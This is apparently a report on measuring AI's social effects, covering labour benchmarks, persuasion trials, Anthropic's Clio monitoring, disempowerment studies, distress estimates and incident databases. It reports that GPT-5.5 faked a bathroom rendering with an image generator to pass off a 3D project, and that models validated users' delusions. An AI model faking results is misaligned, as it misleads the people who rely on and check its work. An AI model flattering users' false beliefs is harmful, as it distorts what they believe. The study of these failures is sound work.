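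Scores have risen quickly since then. The previous record was 4.17 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The figure for Fable 5 was 16.1 per cent when *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported the update in July.

Part of that rise comes from the set-up around the models, which the Center for AI Safety also changed. Each agent now had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the original runs had one hour and little relevant software, although the researchers had already extended the time limit and added software before the latest round. The budget per project was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose higher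 prices would otherwise have cut many projects short. To isolate a model's contribution, the evaluators would also have to run the old models in the new set-up.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval but only 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the gap comes from the kinds of work each test includes. The Remote Labor Index favours projects whose results evaluators can look at or listen to, such as 3D models and video, while GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. A single score for how much work a model can do would have to weight each kind of work by its share of the economy, and neither test covers enough of the economy to provide those weights.

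A firm deciding whether to adopt Fable 5 needs to know the cost per acceptable result, which the automation rate alone doesn't give. If the model used its whole budget of $150 on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing (150/0.158), more than the $633 that the average freelancer charged. The true cost is lower, because the budget is a ceiling and a client would choose projects that the model does well.

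Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge. After being calibrated on older models, it ranked the newer ones correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the rate human graders gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake the rendering of a bathroom, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model. An automated judge may miss such faults if it has the same weaknesses as the AI that did the work.

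Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing this fixed bundle of projects. Fixed bundles are a familiar problem for ordinary price indices because people change what they buy, and this seems to be happening in freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork on 10 November 2026, found shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. A test built from past projects cannot cover kinds of projects that clients have only just begun to commission.

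### From isolated tasks to finished work

Both tests leave out much of what people do at work. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data or talking to other people, and its prompts supply context that an employee would have to find. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with the client. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on such tests rise. But they conclude that even very high scores would indicate that people were delegating and checking more work, as programmers now do, and would not show that AI could take over whole jobs.

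For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its staff had done and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of staff. None of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

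Epoch AI is a single, unusual employer, and two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, if two models that look equal on benchmarks can differ by 17 points in one workplace, an estimate of how much each contributes to job losses could be badly wrong even before it accounts for adoption or prices.

Evidence on the next link, from individual tasks to a team's output, is better in software than elsewhere. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

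Both figures can be true if coding is only part of the work needed to release a program. If coding is a share *f* of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times faster while the rest takes as long as before, the time per release falls to (1 − *f*) + *f*/2.8 of its former length. Releases rise by 30 per cent if *f* is about 0.36, so the figures fit a process in which design, review, testing and decisions take up almost two-thirds of the work. They would also fit a large increase in small code changes with little value. Either way, someone who forecast the growth in software firms' output from the gain in coding alone would have overestimated the increase about sixfold, and a forecast of programmers' jobs based on that estimate would also have been wrong.

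Economists' exposure measures, which score each occupation by the extent to which AI could do its tasks, start from the same link and have the same limitation.

### Experiments on persuasion

Tests with people can follow a model's effect on beliefs further than task tests can follow its effect on jobs, because a change in belief happens within an individual. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group gave ratings without the persuasive conversation.

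The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points on average, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although the latter two were probably larger models. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect remained a month later.

The most useful result for attribution is that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. By comparison, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute such differences between versions to post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how the model behaves. In their own post-training, they trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive and sent that reply, which helped to raise persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent.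 The choice of instructions changed persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent, and telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point.

When these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate. A developer who tested only persuasion, or only accuracy on a standard benchmark, would miss the connection.

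These experiments isolate differences between models. They randomly assign participants to a model, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Participants cannot switch models, and they rarely know one another, so one person's conversation does not affect another person's rating. The difference between the groups is therefore the effect of the model version per conversation, with the user held constant.

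The main practical limit is sample size. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, then as a rule of thumb a trial needs about 1,200 people per model to detect a difference of 3.5 points, and 14,400 to detect a difference of one point. Adjusting for each person's first rating reduces these numbers, but a developer that releases an update every few weeks would still find it expensive to check each one for small changes.

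The removal effect can be much smaller here too. A campaign that lost access to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and switched to GPT-4.5 would lose only slightly more than one of nearly twelve points per conversation.

Such trials can measure outcomes other than opinion as well, including emotional reliance on a chatbot.

### Multiplying up to an electorate

The effect of such conversations on an electorate's average opinion depends on how much one conversation shifts opinion, what share of voters have one, and how much of the shift lasts until polling day. The experiment measured the first factor and, over one month, the third, but it gives no evidence about the second. Take the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, and suppose that 40 per cent of the effect lasts until polling day. If 5 per cent of the electorate has one such conversation, the average opinion shifts by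 3.5 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.07 points on the 100-point scale. If half the electorate has one, the shift is 0.7 points.

Getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot is harder outside an experiment. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid, while most voters have no reason to spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for exposure in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. They estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching voters, would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods, but judged that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily.

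The multiplication also assumes that all the conversations push in the same direction. In the experiments, a researcher chose which side the model argued for. If two parties use equally persuasive models on similar numbers of people, many individuals may change their minds while the average opinion stays the same. In ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to persuade, the relevant quantity is any slant in its normal answers, which an experiment with a partisan instruction does not measure.

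Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, measured support for actual candidates rather than opinions on issues. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about ten points. The effect was thus far smaller where people had already heard a great deal about the candidates. An effect measured in one country or on one issue is a poor guide to the effect in another, and an effect measured at the start of a campaign may not hold at the end.

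Finally, the sum assumes that nobody reacts. People may repeat a chatbot's claim to their friends, which would make the total effect larger than the sum, or journalists may expose the claim, which would make it smaller. Repeated conversations may also have less effect each time. A trial could capture some of this by randomising whole towns or social networks, but it would have to be much bigger, and if the model were already available to everyone, the control towns would use it too.

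Despite these limits, the experiments are just as valuable for comparing models. If the later links are about the same for two models, the ratio of their effects per conversation is a reasonable estimate of the ratio of their effects on the public, even when nobody can estimate the size of either public effect. That condition is plausible for two versions of one chatbot with the same users, but much less so for two companies' products, which may attract different people and questions.

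### Who does the testing

Developers have the models first, and only they have the data that some tests need, but they have been publishing less about certain social impacts. One version of the study by Reuel and colleagues examined the 186 release reports alongside 183 later sources. Of those later sources, 152 came entirely from outsiders, 13 came entirely from developers, and 18 were developers' comparisons of their own models with other developers' models.

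Reporting has declined most clearly on environmental costs. On the study's 0-to-3 scale for detail, the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25, and the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Reporting on bias also fell, though less steadily. Meta's reports for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 each scored 3 for bias, and its report for Llama 4 scored 1. The industry average for bias then recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Each quarter includes so few models that the average can change just because different companies released them.

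Interviews with developers suggest that some of the gaps are deliberate. One interviewee at a company said that in the current political climate bias is "something we downplay", and that evaluations tend to happen only when they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. Another said that firms avoid reporting on the environment because they do not want to look bad. The interviewees were few and anonymous, but the environmental scores support their accounts. Companies used to publish environmental figures, so they cannot have stopped mainly because the figures are hard to measure.

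Other subjects are difficult for outsiders to evaluate. Only about 12 per cent of developers' reports mentioned the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content, and outsiders cannot fill that gap without knowing how many people a developer employed, where, and for what work.

Reuel and colleagues left effects on people and society out of scope. This is fair for judging developers' reports, since it would be odd to give a company a zero for failing to measure national employment. But it means the study cannot show whether anyone tried to connect a model's measured properties to a social outcome, a connection it leaves to future research. The scores also record only how much detail a report contains, so a detailed but badly designed evaluation could receive full marks.

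Developers could fill part of the gap with little extra work. For a task test, they could publish the cost per acceptable result and the time needed to check results, along with the success rate and the set-up. For a persuasion test, they could publish the difference from the previous version with its margin of error. Economists and political scientists could then combine these figures with their own estimates of adoption and adjustment, which they cannot do with a single score.

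### Whether a test can follow cascading effects

Neumann and Singh (2026) propose a different extension in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They argue that auditors mostly examine either a model or a finished application, and pay too little attention to how the parts in between affect one another. These parts include filters, databases, standing instructions and users' saved preferences, and different companies often control them. Neumann and Singh call the accumulated interactions a cascade.

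Their example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its employees. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and working late, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The system has turned a passing complaint into a formal report to the employer. Someone testing the language model alone might find its reply entirely suitable, given the plan and context it received.

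A tester can include some of this before release by running the model with various instructions, filters and databases. But six components with four settings each already make 4,096 systems, before counting different users, and an agent may choose its tools only while it is working. So the tester has to sample, preferably from the set-ups that customers use most, and will miss interactions with components that another company adds later. Neumann and Singh therefore present the study of cascades as a complement to model tests, and recommend tracing data as it passes between components. Their paper proposes a direction for research and does not yet report a trial of the method.

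If such tracing worked, it could show whether a harmful result came from the model, the outside classifier or the combination, and hence which company could have prevented it. Sometimes the result would come from the combination, for example when both causes were necessary, and then the trace would not show how much of the harm to attribute to each.

Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to mean the components and organisations that produce a system's behaviour, so this method does not follow a model's effects into the labour market or public debate. A competitor that cuts its prices, or a newspaper that loses its readers, is not part of that supply chain and does not appear in its data.

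A model test could not measure those wider effects either. In the software example, a laboratory could measure how much faster programmers write code, and a longer study could follow a team through to a release. But the laboratory could not find out whether the industry then employs fewer programmers, because that depends on how other firms and their customers respond once they have the model. Similarly, tests of whether a model would help someone seize power can show which requests the model complies with, but not how courts, officials and rivals would react.

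## Monitoring use after release

After release, a provider can learn what people ask its model to do, how often, and what the model replies. These records cover adoption, the second link in the chain from a model's capabilities to a social outcome, and occasionally provide limited evidence of direct effects. But the conversations are private, and a large provider handles far more of them than its staff could read, so monitoring depends on software that turns conversations into statistics.

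### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the software Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models. The software first prompts a model with set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. It computes simpler features, such as the number of turns, with ordinary code.

Clio then converts the answers to one of these questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. A standard method, k-means, sorts the answers into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary. There may be thousands of groups, so Clio also nests them. An analyst can start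 at "writing assistance" and work down to requests for help with a dark comedy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Four safeguards protect privacy. The model that answers the questions and the model that writes the summaries both have instructions to leave out private details. Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from the output of such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. Another model then reads the finished summaries and removes any that still contain private information. These safeguards don't provide a mathematical guarantee, but when Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries.

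In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the original tests did not cover how the model behaved or how the user felt, which matter most for measuring harm. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, and Clio's instructions slightly favour summaries that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a correct answer without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use the groups to find out what kinds of problem occur, and to count them with fixed categories that include an option for "nothing notable".

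Clio can detect some harms that no single conversation would reveal. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group sizes and can trace results to accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. Clio could reveal the network because all the accounts were using Claude. If the network had spread its requests across five providers, each provider would have had a smaller and less suspicious group to find.

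### What people use Claude and ChatGPT for

Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Economists also use the reports to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI. Earlier releases each covered a single week. The January 2026 release drew on a million consumer conversations and a million requests from business software, according to iAfrica. For the latest release, in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

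The June release sorts conversations into more than thirty categories by their main output. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, the most common were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent).

It also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, a tool mainly for programmers, averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. People who wanted a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of discussion in chat but gave a single instruction in Claude Code. When Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models, a gap of 0.26 points remained, so the product probably matters more than the model. This makes job losses harder to attribute, because the same model may assist a worker in one product and do most of the task in another.

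Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and more than a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 per cent chance of losing theirs. These answers are expectations, and the respondents were not typical of workers in general. About 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 per cent of US employment, and only 12 per cent were women.

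More specialised studies have followed, including Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions.

The main study of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and other economists at OpenAI and elsewhere. It traces ChatGPT's growth from November 2022 to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. Some 700 million people were sending more than 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. The study used automated classifiers on a sample that OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts at 1.5 million conversations. The news site DESIblitz reported that about 49 per cent of requests sought information or advice, and that more than 70 per cent of use was unrelated to work.

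ChatGPT's users seem to bring it more personal matters than Claude's users do, although the two companies define their categories differently and the studies are a year apart. Researchers therefore cannot simply apply a rate of harm measured on one service to the other.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Counting uses does not measure how many harms occur. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one kind of harm directly in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

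A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. It rated the potential for each outcome as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233.

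Of all conversations, 0.076 per cent had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements and actions was less common, but both rates were above 0.01 per cent. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted value judgements.

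The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the total. A provider could therefore report a lower overall rate than a competitor just because more of its customers are programmers.

To measure the trend over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

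Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to those models. It continued over several months, whereas a rise caused by the release alone should have appeared at once. Rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. If better models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining rated conversations. Anthropic could separate some of these causes by giving the same opening messages to the old and new models, although that would not show how real users respond over fifty exchanges. A sudden change, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in 2025, allows a cleaner comparison.

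Users gave the flagged conversations a higher proportion of thumbs up than other conversations. This suggests that a provider could cause the harm by training models to produce replies that users rate highly. But when the researchers selected replies using scores from a model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people prefer, the rate of disempowering replies changed little.

### From a rare rate to a headcount

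Sharma and colleagues multiply their rate by an assumed 100 million conversations a day, which gives 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The number of people would be smaller, since one person may have several. With a rate this low, even a very accurate classifier can get the count badly wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations, it would produce about a million false cases a day. If 76,000 were real, that would be about 13 false cases for every real one.

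The classifier must have been much better than that, because it flagged 0.076 per cent in total, rightly or wrongly. But its false positive rate could have been anywhere from zero to 0.076 per cent, and the number of real cases depends almost entirely on where in that range it was.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False cases per day | Real cases among the 76,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 66,000 |
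| 0.05% | 50,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.07% | 70,000 | 6,000 |

The study's validation cannot settle this. One person rated 50 conversations on seven measures. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. If someone checked 50 harmless conversations and found no false positives, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Showing in this way that the rate was below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false positives.

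Reading a few hundred of the roughly 1,140 conversations that the classifier flagged as severe, to check how many really were, would take far less work. The researchers could not do this because they did not look at users' data without permission. They describe their figures for actual harm as probably a lower bound, since many people never tell the chatbot about their regrets. That would be right if the classifier made no false positives, but the number of false positives is unknown, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

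Comparisons between versions of a model are more robust than totals. If a classifier makes the same mistakes on both versions, most of them cancel when a researcher subtracts one rate from the other. The mistakes may differ if the new version writes in a different style, for example with more emphatic praise that the classifier mislabels as flattery.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, with 800 million weekly users these rates correspond to about 560,000 people in the first group and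 1.2 million in each of the other two.

OpenAI cautioned that the estimates were rough and that the categories overlap. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* nevertheless repeats a figure from *Wired* of about 2.4 million people for the last two categories combined, which assumes that nobody belongs to both. If the two categories overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million. False positives would also inflate the count, by 80,000 people for every hundredth of a percentage point.

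More importantly, these are counts of people in distress who use ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not estimate how many would have been in distress without it. Some probably turned to ChatGPT because they were already unwell. It may have helped some of them and harmed others, and the counts would include both groups.

The same announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also gives a figure closer to what an evaluator of one model needs. It reports that, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, an update reduced the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 per cent. This figure compares versions of the model, but it measures only their replies, and nobody knows how far the update changed what happened to users.

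### A trial alongside the usage records

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined how ChatGPT use relates to well-being. It combined an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, a survey of more than 4,000 users and a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. Trial participants used ChatGPT by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and had either personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject.

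In the usage records, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In both the records and the trial, very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. The effects of voice were mixed, and depended on how people felt at the start and how long they used the chatbot.

In the trial, researchers randomised the kind of conversation, but participants largely decided how much to use ChatGPT. The link between heavy use and dependence is therefore only a correlation, and lonely people may simply have used ChatGPT more. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have felt with no chatbot or with a competitor's. To detect an effect of the model version, researchers would also have to randomise the version and follow people's lives outside their conversations.

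### What the records leave out

Usage records do not cover what users do after a conversation ends. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot observe how conversations lead to actions or effects in the world. Someone who loses a friend over a message that Claude wrote may never mention it to Claude. Effects on employment are even harder to observe, because a firm's decision not to hire does not appear in the records.

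Most analyses also treat each conversation separately, although a delusion or dependence may develop over months. OpenAI has since worked on safeguards that carry context between conversations, for cases of self-harm and harm to others. It describes recognising risks that only become clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

Each provider sees only the conversations on its own service. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as severe, Claude had confirmed users' beliefs that they were divine beings or time travellers. These users often cited replies from other AI systems as further evidence. Anthropic has records only of the conversations with Claude, so it cannot tell from them whether Claude started the belief, reinforced one that came from another chatbot, or made little difference.

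Providers' data also omits whole categories of use. The disempowerment study covered only consumer conversations, and the Economic Index includes business software only when it connects to Anthropic directly rather than through another company's cloud service. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider receives the conversations. The data can't include people who use no AI, though they are the natural comparison group for almost any estimate of harm.

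Using Claude to judge Claude is also a problem, because training that has made a model too ready to flatter may also lead it to rate flattery as normal. Outside evidence can reveal some of these errors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, and found that its estimates correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study. Similar checks for harm would need clinicians or other people to rate the same conversations independently.

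### Access for outside researchers

Providers largely decide what to study and publish, apart from what European law requires. Outsiders can analyse public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, but these contain a larger share of casual use than the providers' own records.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford wrote their own questions. Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations for each group, using Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), and gave the researchers only aggregated results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block an unflattering conclusion.

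The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such tasks themselves. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model, and early results suggest that newer models save more time. This compares versions on real work, but users chose which model to use and for which tasks.

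The company still kept a good deal of control. Anthropic chose three research groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, and removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters in each study, mainly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. The researchers could not check this against the conversations. They had tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

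The objection to giving outsiders more information is partly about privacy. Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans much higher minimum group sizes, which will protect users but make rare harms harder to see. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a rate of 0.076 per cent gives 190 cases. If these were split evenly among four kinds of harm, each group would have fewer than 50 cases, so a minimum size of 50 would hide all four kinds, either by dropping the groups or by merging them with others.

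The other objection is commercial. Tamkin and colleagues write that competition discourages providers from releasing usage data, even when publication would be in the public interest, because rivals could learn about a provider's customers from it. A company that looks hard for harm and publishes what it finds may also appear worse than one that does not look. A requirement that applied to every provider would reduce both disadvantages.

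Sharma and colleagues have published their definitions and prompts so that others can take the same measurements elsewhere. An independent body could run them at each major provider with the same classifier. It could estimate the false positives by having people read a sample of conversations whose users had agreed to this. It could publish the rates and keep the number of conversations at each provider confidential, but it would need those numbers to convert the rates into cases and compare totals across providers.

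## Counting reported incidents

Usage records stop when a conversation ends, but victims, journalists and courts sometimes report what happened afterwards. Incident databases collect these reports. Two of the best known are the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both contain many cases in which AI apparently hurt someone, but neither was built to measure harm to a whole society or to determine how much of it each model caused.

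### How the two databases work

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news articles, court filings and other documents, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played an important part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The system need not have been the main cause, but editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who is using a cloned voice, that counts as near harm. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it.

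*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters accounted for more than 70 per cent of the incidents published by then. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a few people happen to read.

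According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of articles about the same event. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write the summaries. An incident must involve actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. In spring 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December the combined total had reached about 19,660.

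Automation makes the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* larger but its counts less reliable. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, so later coverage of the same event may become a separate entry. On 4 December 2026, it had two entries for what appears to be the same fall in the price of bitcoin, after investors began to fear that AI would break bitcoin's encryption. The next day it classed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had stepped in before the victim lost any money.

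### How often an entry identifies the model

The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the developer, the deployer (whoever used or operated the system), the harmed parties and the "implicated systems", where editors can name a product or model. The OECD's public listing shows the country, industry, affected groups and type of harm, but has no field for the developer or model.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often entries identify the model. The closest figures are in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which combined these two databases with a third and merged the duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use (45 per cent), it could find no named organisation that had provided or deployed the system, let alone a model. This is unsurprising, since the victim of a deepfake scam rarely learns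 what software the scammer used.

A model inside another company's product is also hard to find. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with company filings to the US securities regulator. They first counted only companies that had provided or deployed the system. Adding companies that had supplied a component, such as a general-purpose model, gained only 53 incidents. The comparison leaves out companies that did not file with the regulator, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the true number must be higher. News reports probably also tend to name the product a customer used rather than the model behind it.

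Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer a developer from "general market prevalence". This is a good rule, even though it leaves gaps in the data. If editors listed OpenAI as the developer whenever an article mentioned an unnamed chatbot, each company's incident count would partly measure its market share.

### Harms that are not events

An editor can create an entry in the AI Incident Database only if they can identify what happened, to whom and in what setting. A hire that never happened does not meet this test, because the person who would have got the job does not know it and the employer has no reason to tell anyone. A slow loss of trust in the news has no particular victim or date. Atherton and McGregor classify studies of such patterns as "issues" unless the studies identify specific events.

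The OECD monitor can record a warning about a diffuse harm more easily than the harm itself. In December 2026, for example, Bill Gates urged the US Congress to regulate AI, warning that it could eliminate many jobs and increase the risk of cyberattacks. The monitor listed the warning as a hazard.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and an entry in an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining harms got through each step, only one in 64 would end up in the database. The second step alone would exclude nearly all jobs that employers never advertised because of AI.

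Incident counts include some harms to public knowledge. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company filings, 65 concerned the information ecosystem and 40 the centralisation of power. In one incident, from November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. That case involved a single company and a known date, and the outlets harmed could be identified. If they had lost the same traffic over several years to a dozen AI products, there might have been no incident to report. The low counts are therefore weak evidence of how common such harms are.

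### What a rising count shows

The number of entries depends on how often using AI causes harm, how much people use it, and how likely they are to report the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) makes the same distinction. If a model's users double and nothing else changes, its incidents should double too, although the model is no more dangerous. Press attention alone can also raise the count. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, therefore analyses the monitor's data as media coverage of 14 themes.

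Mengesha and colleagues show how much this matters using chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They searched the OECD monitor for matching entries, removed duplicates and general articles, and then made a separate estimate from usage figures.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
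| Estimated conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated number of these with an inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an inadequate reply | 60% | 33% |

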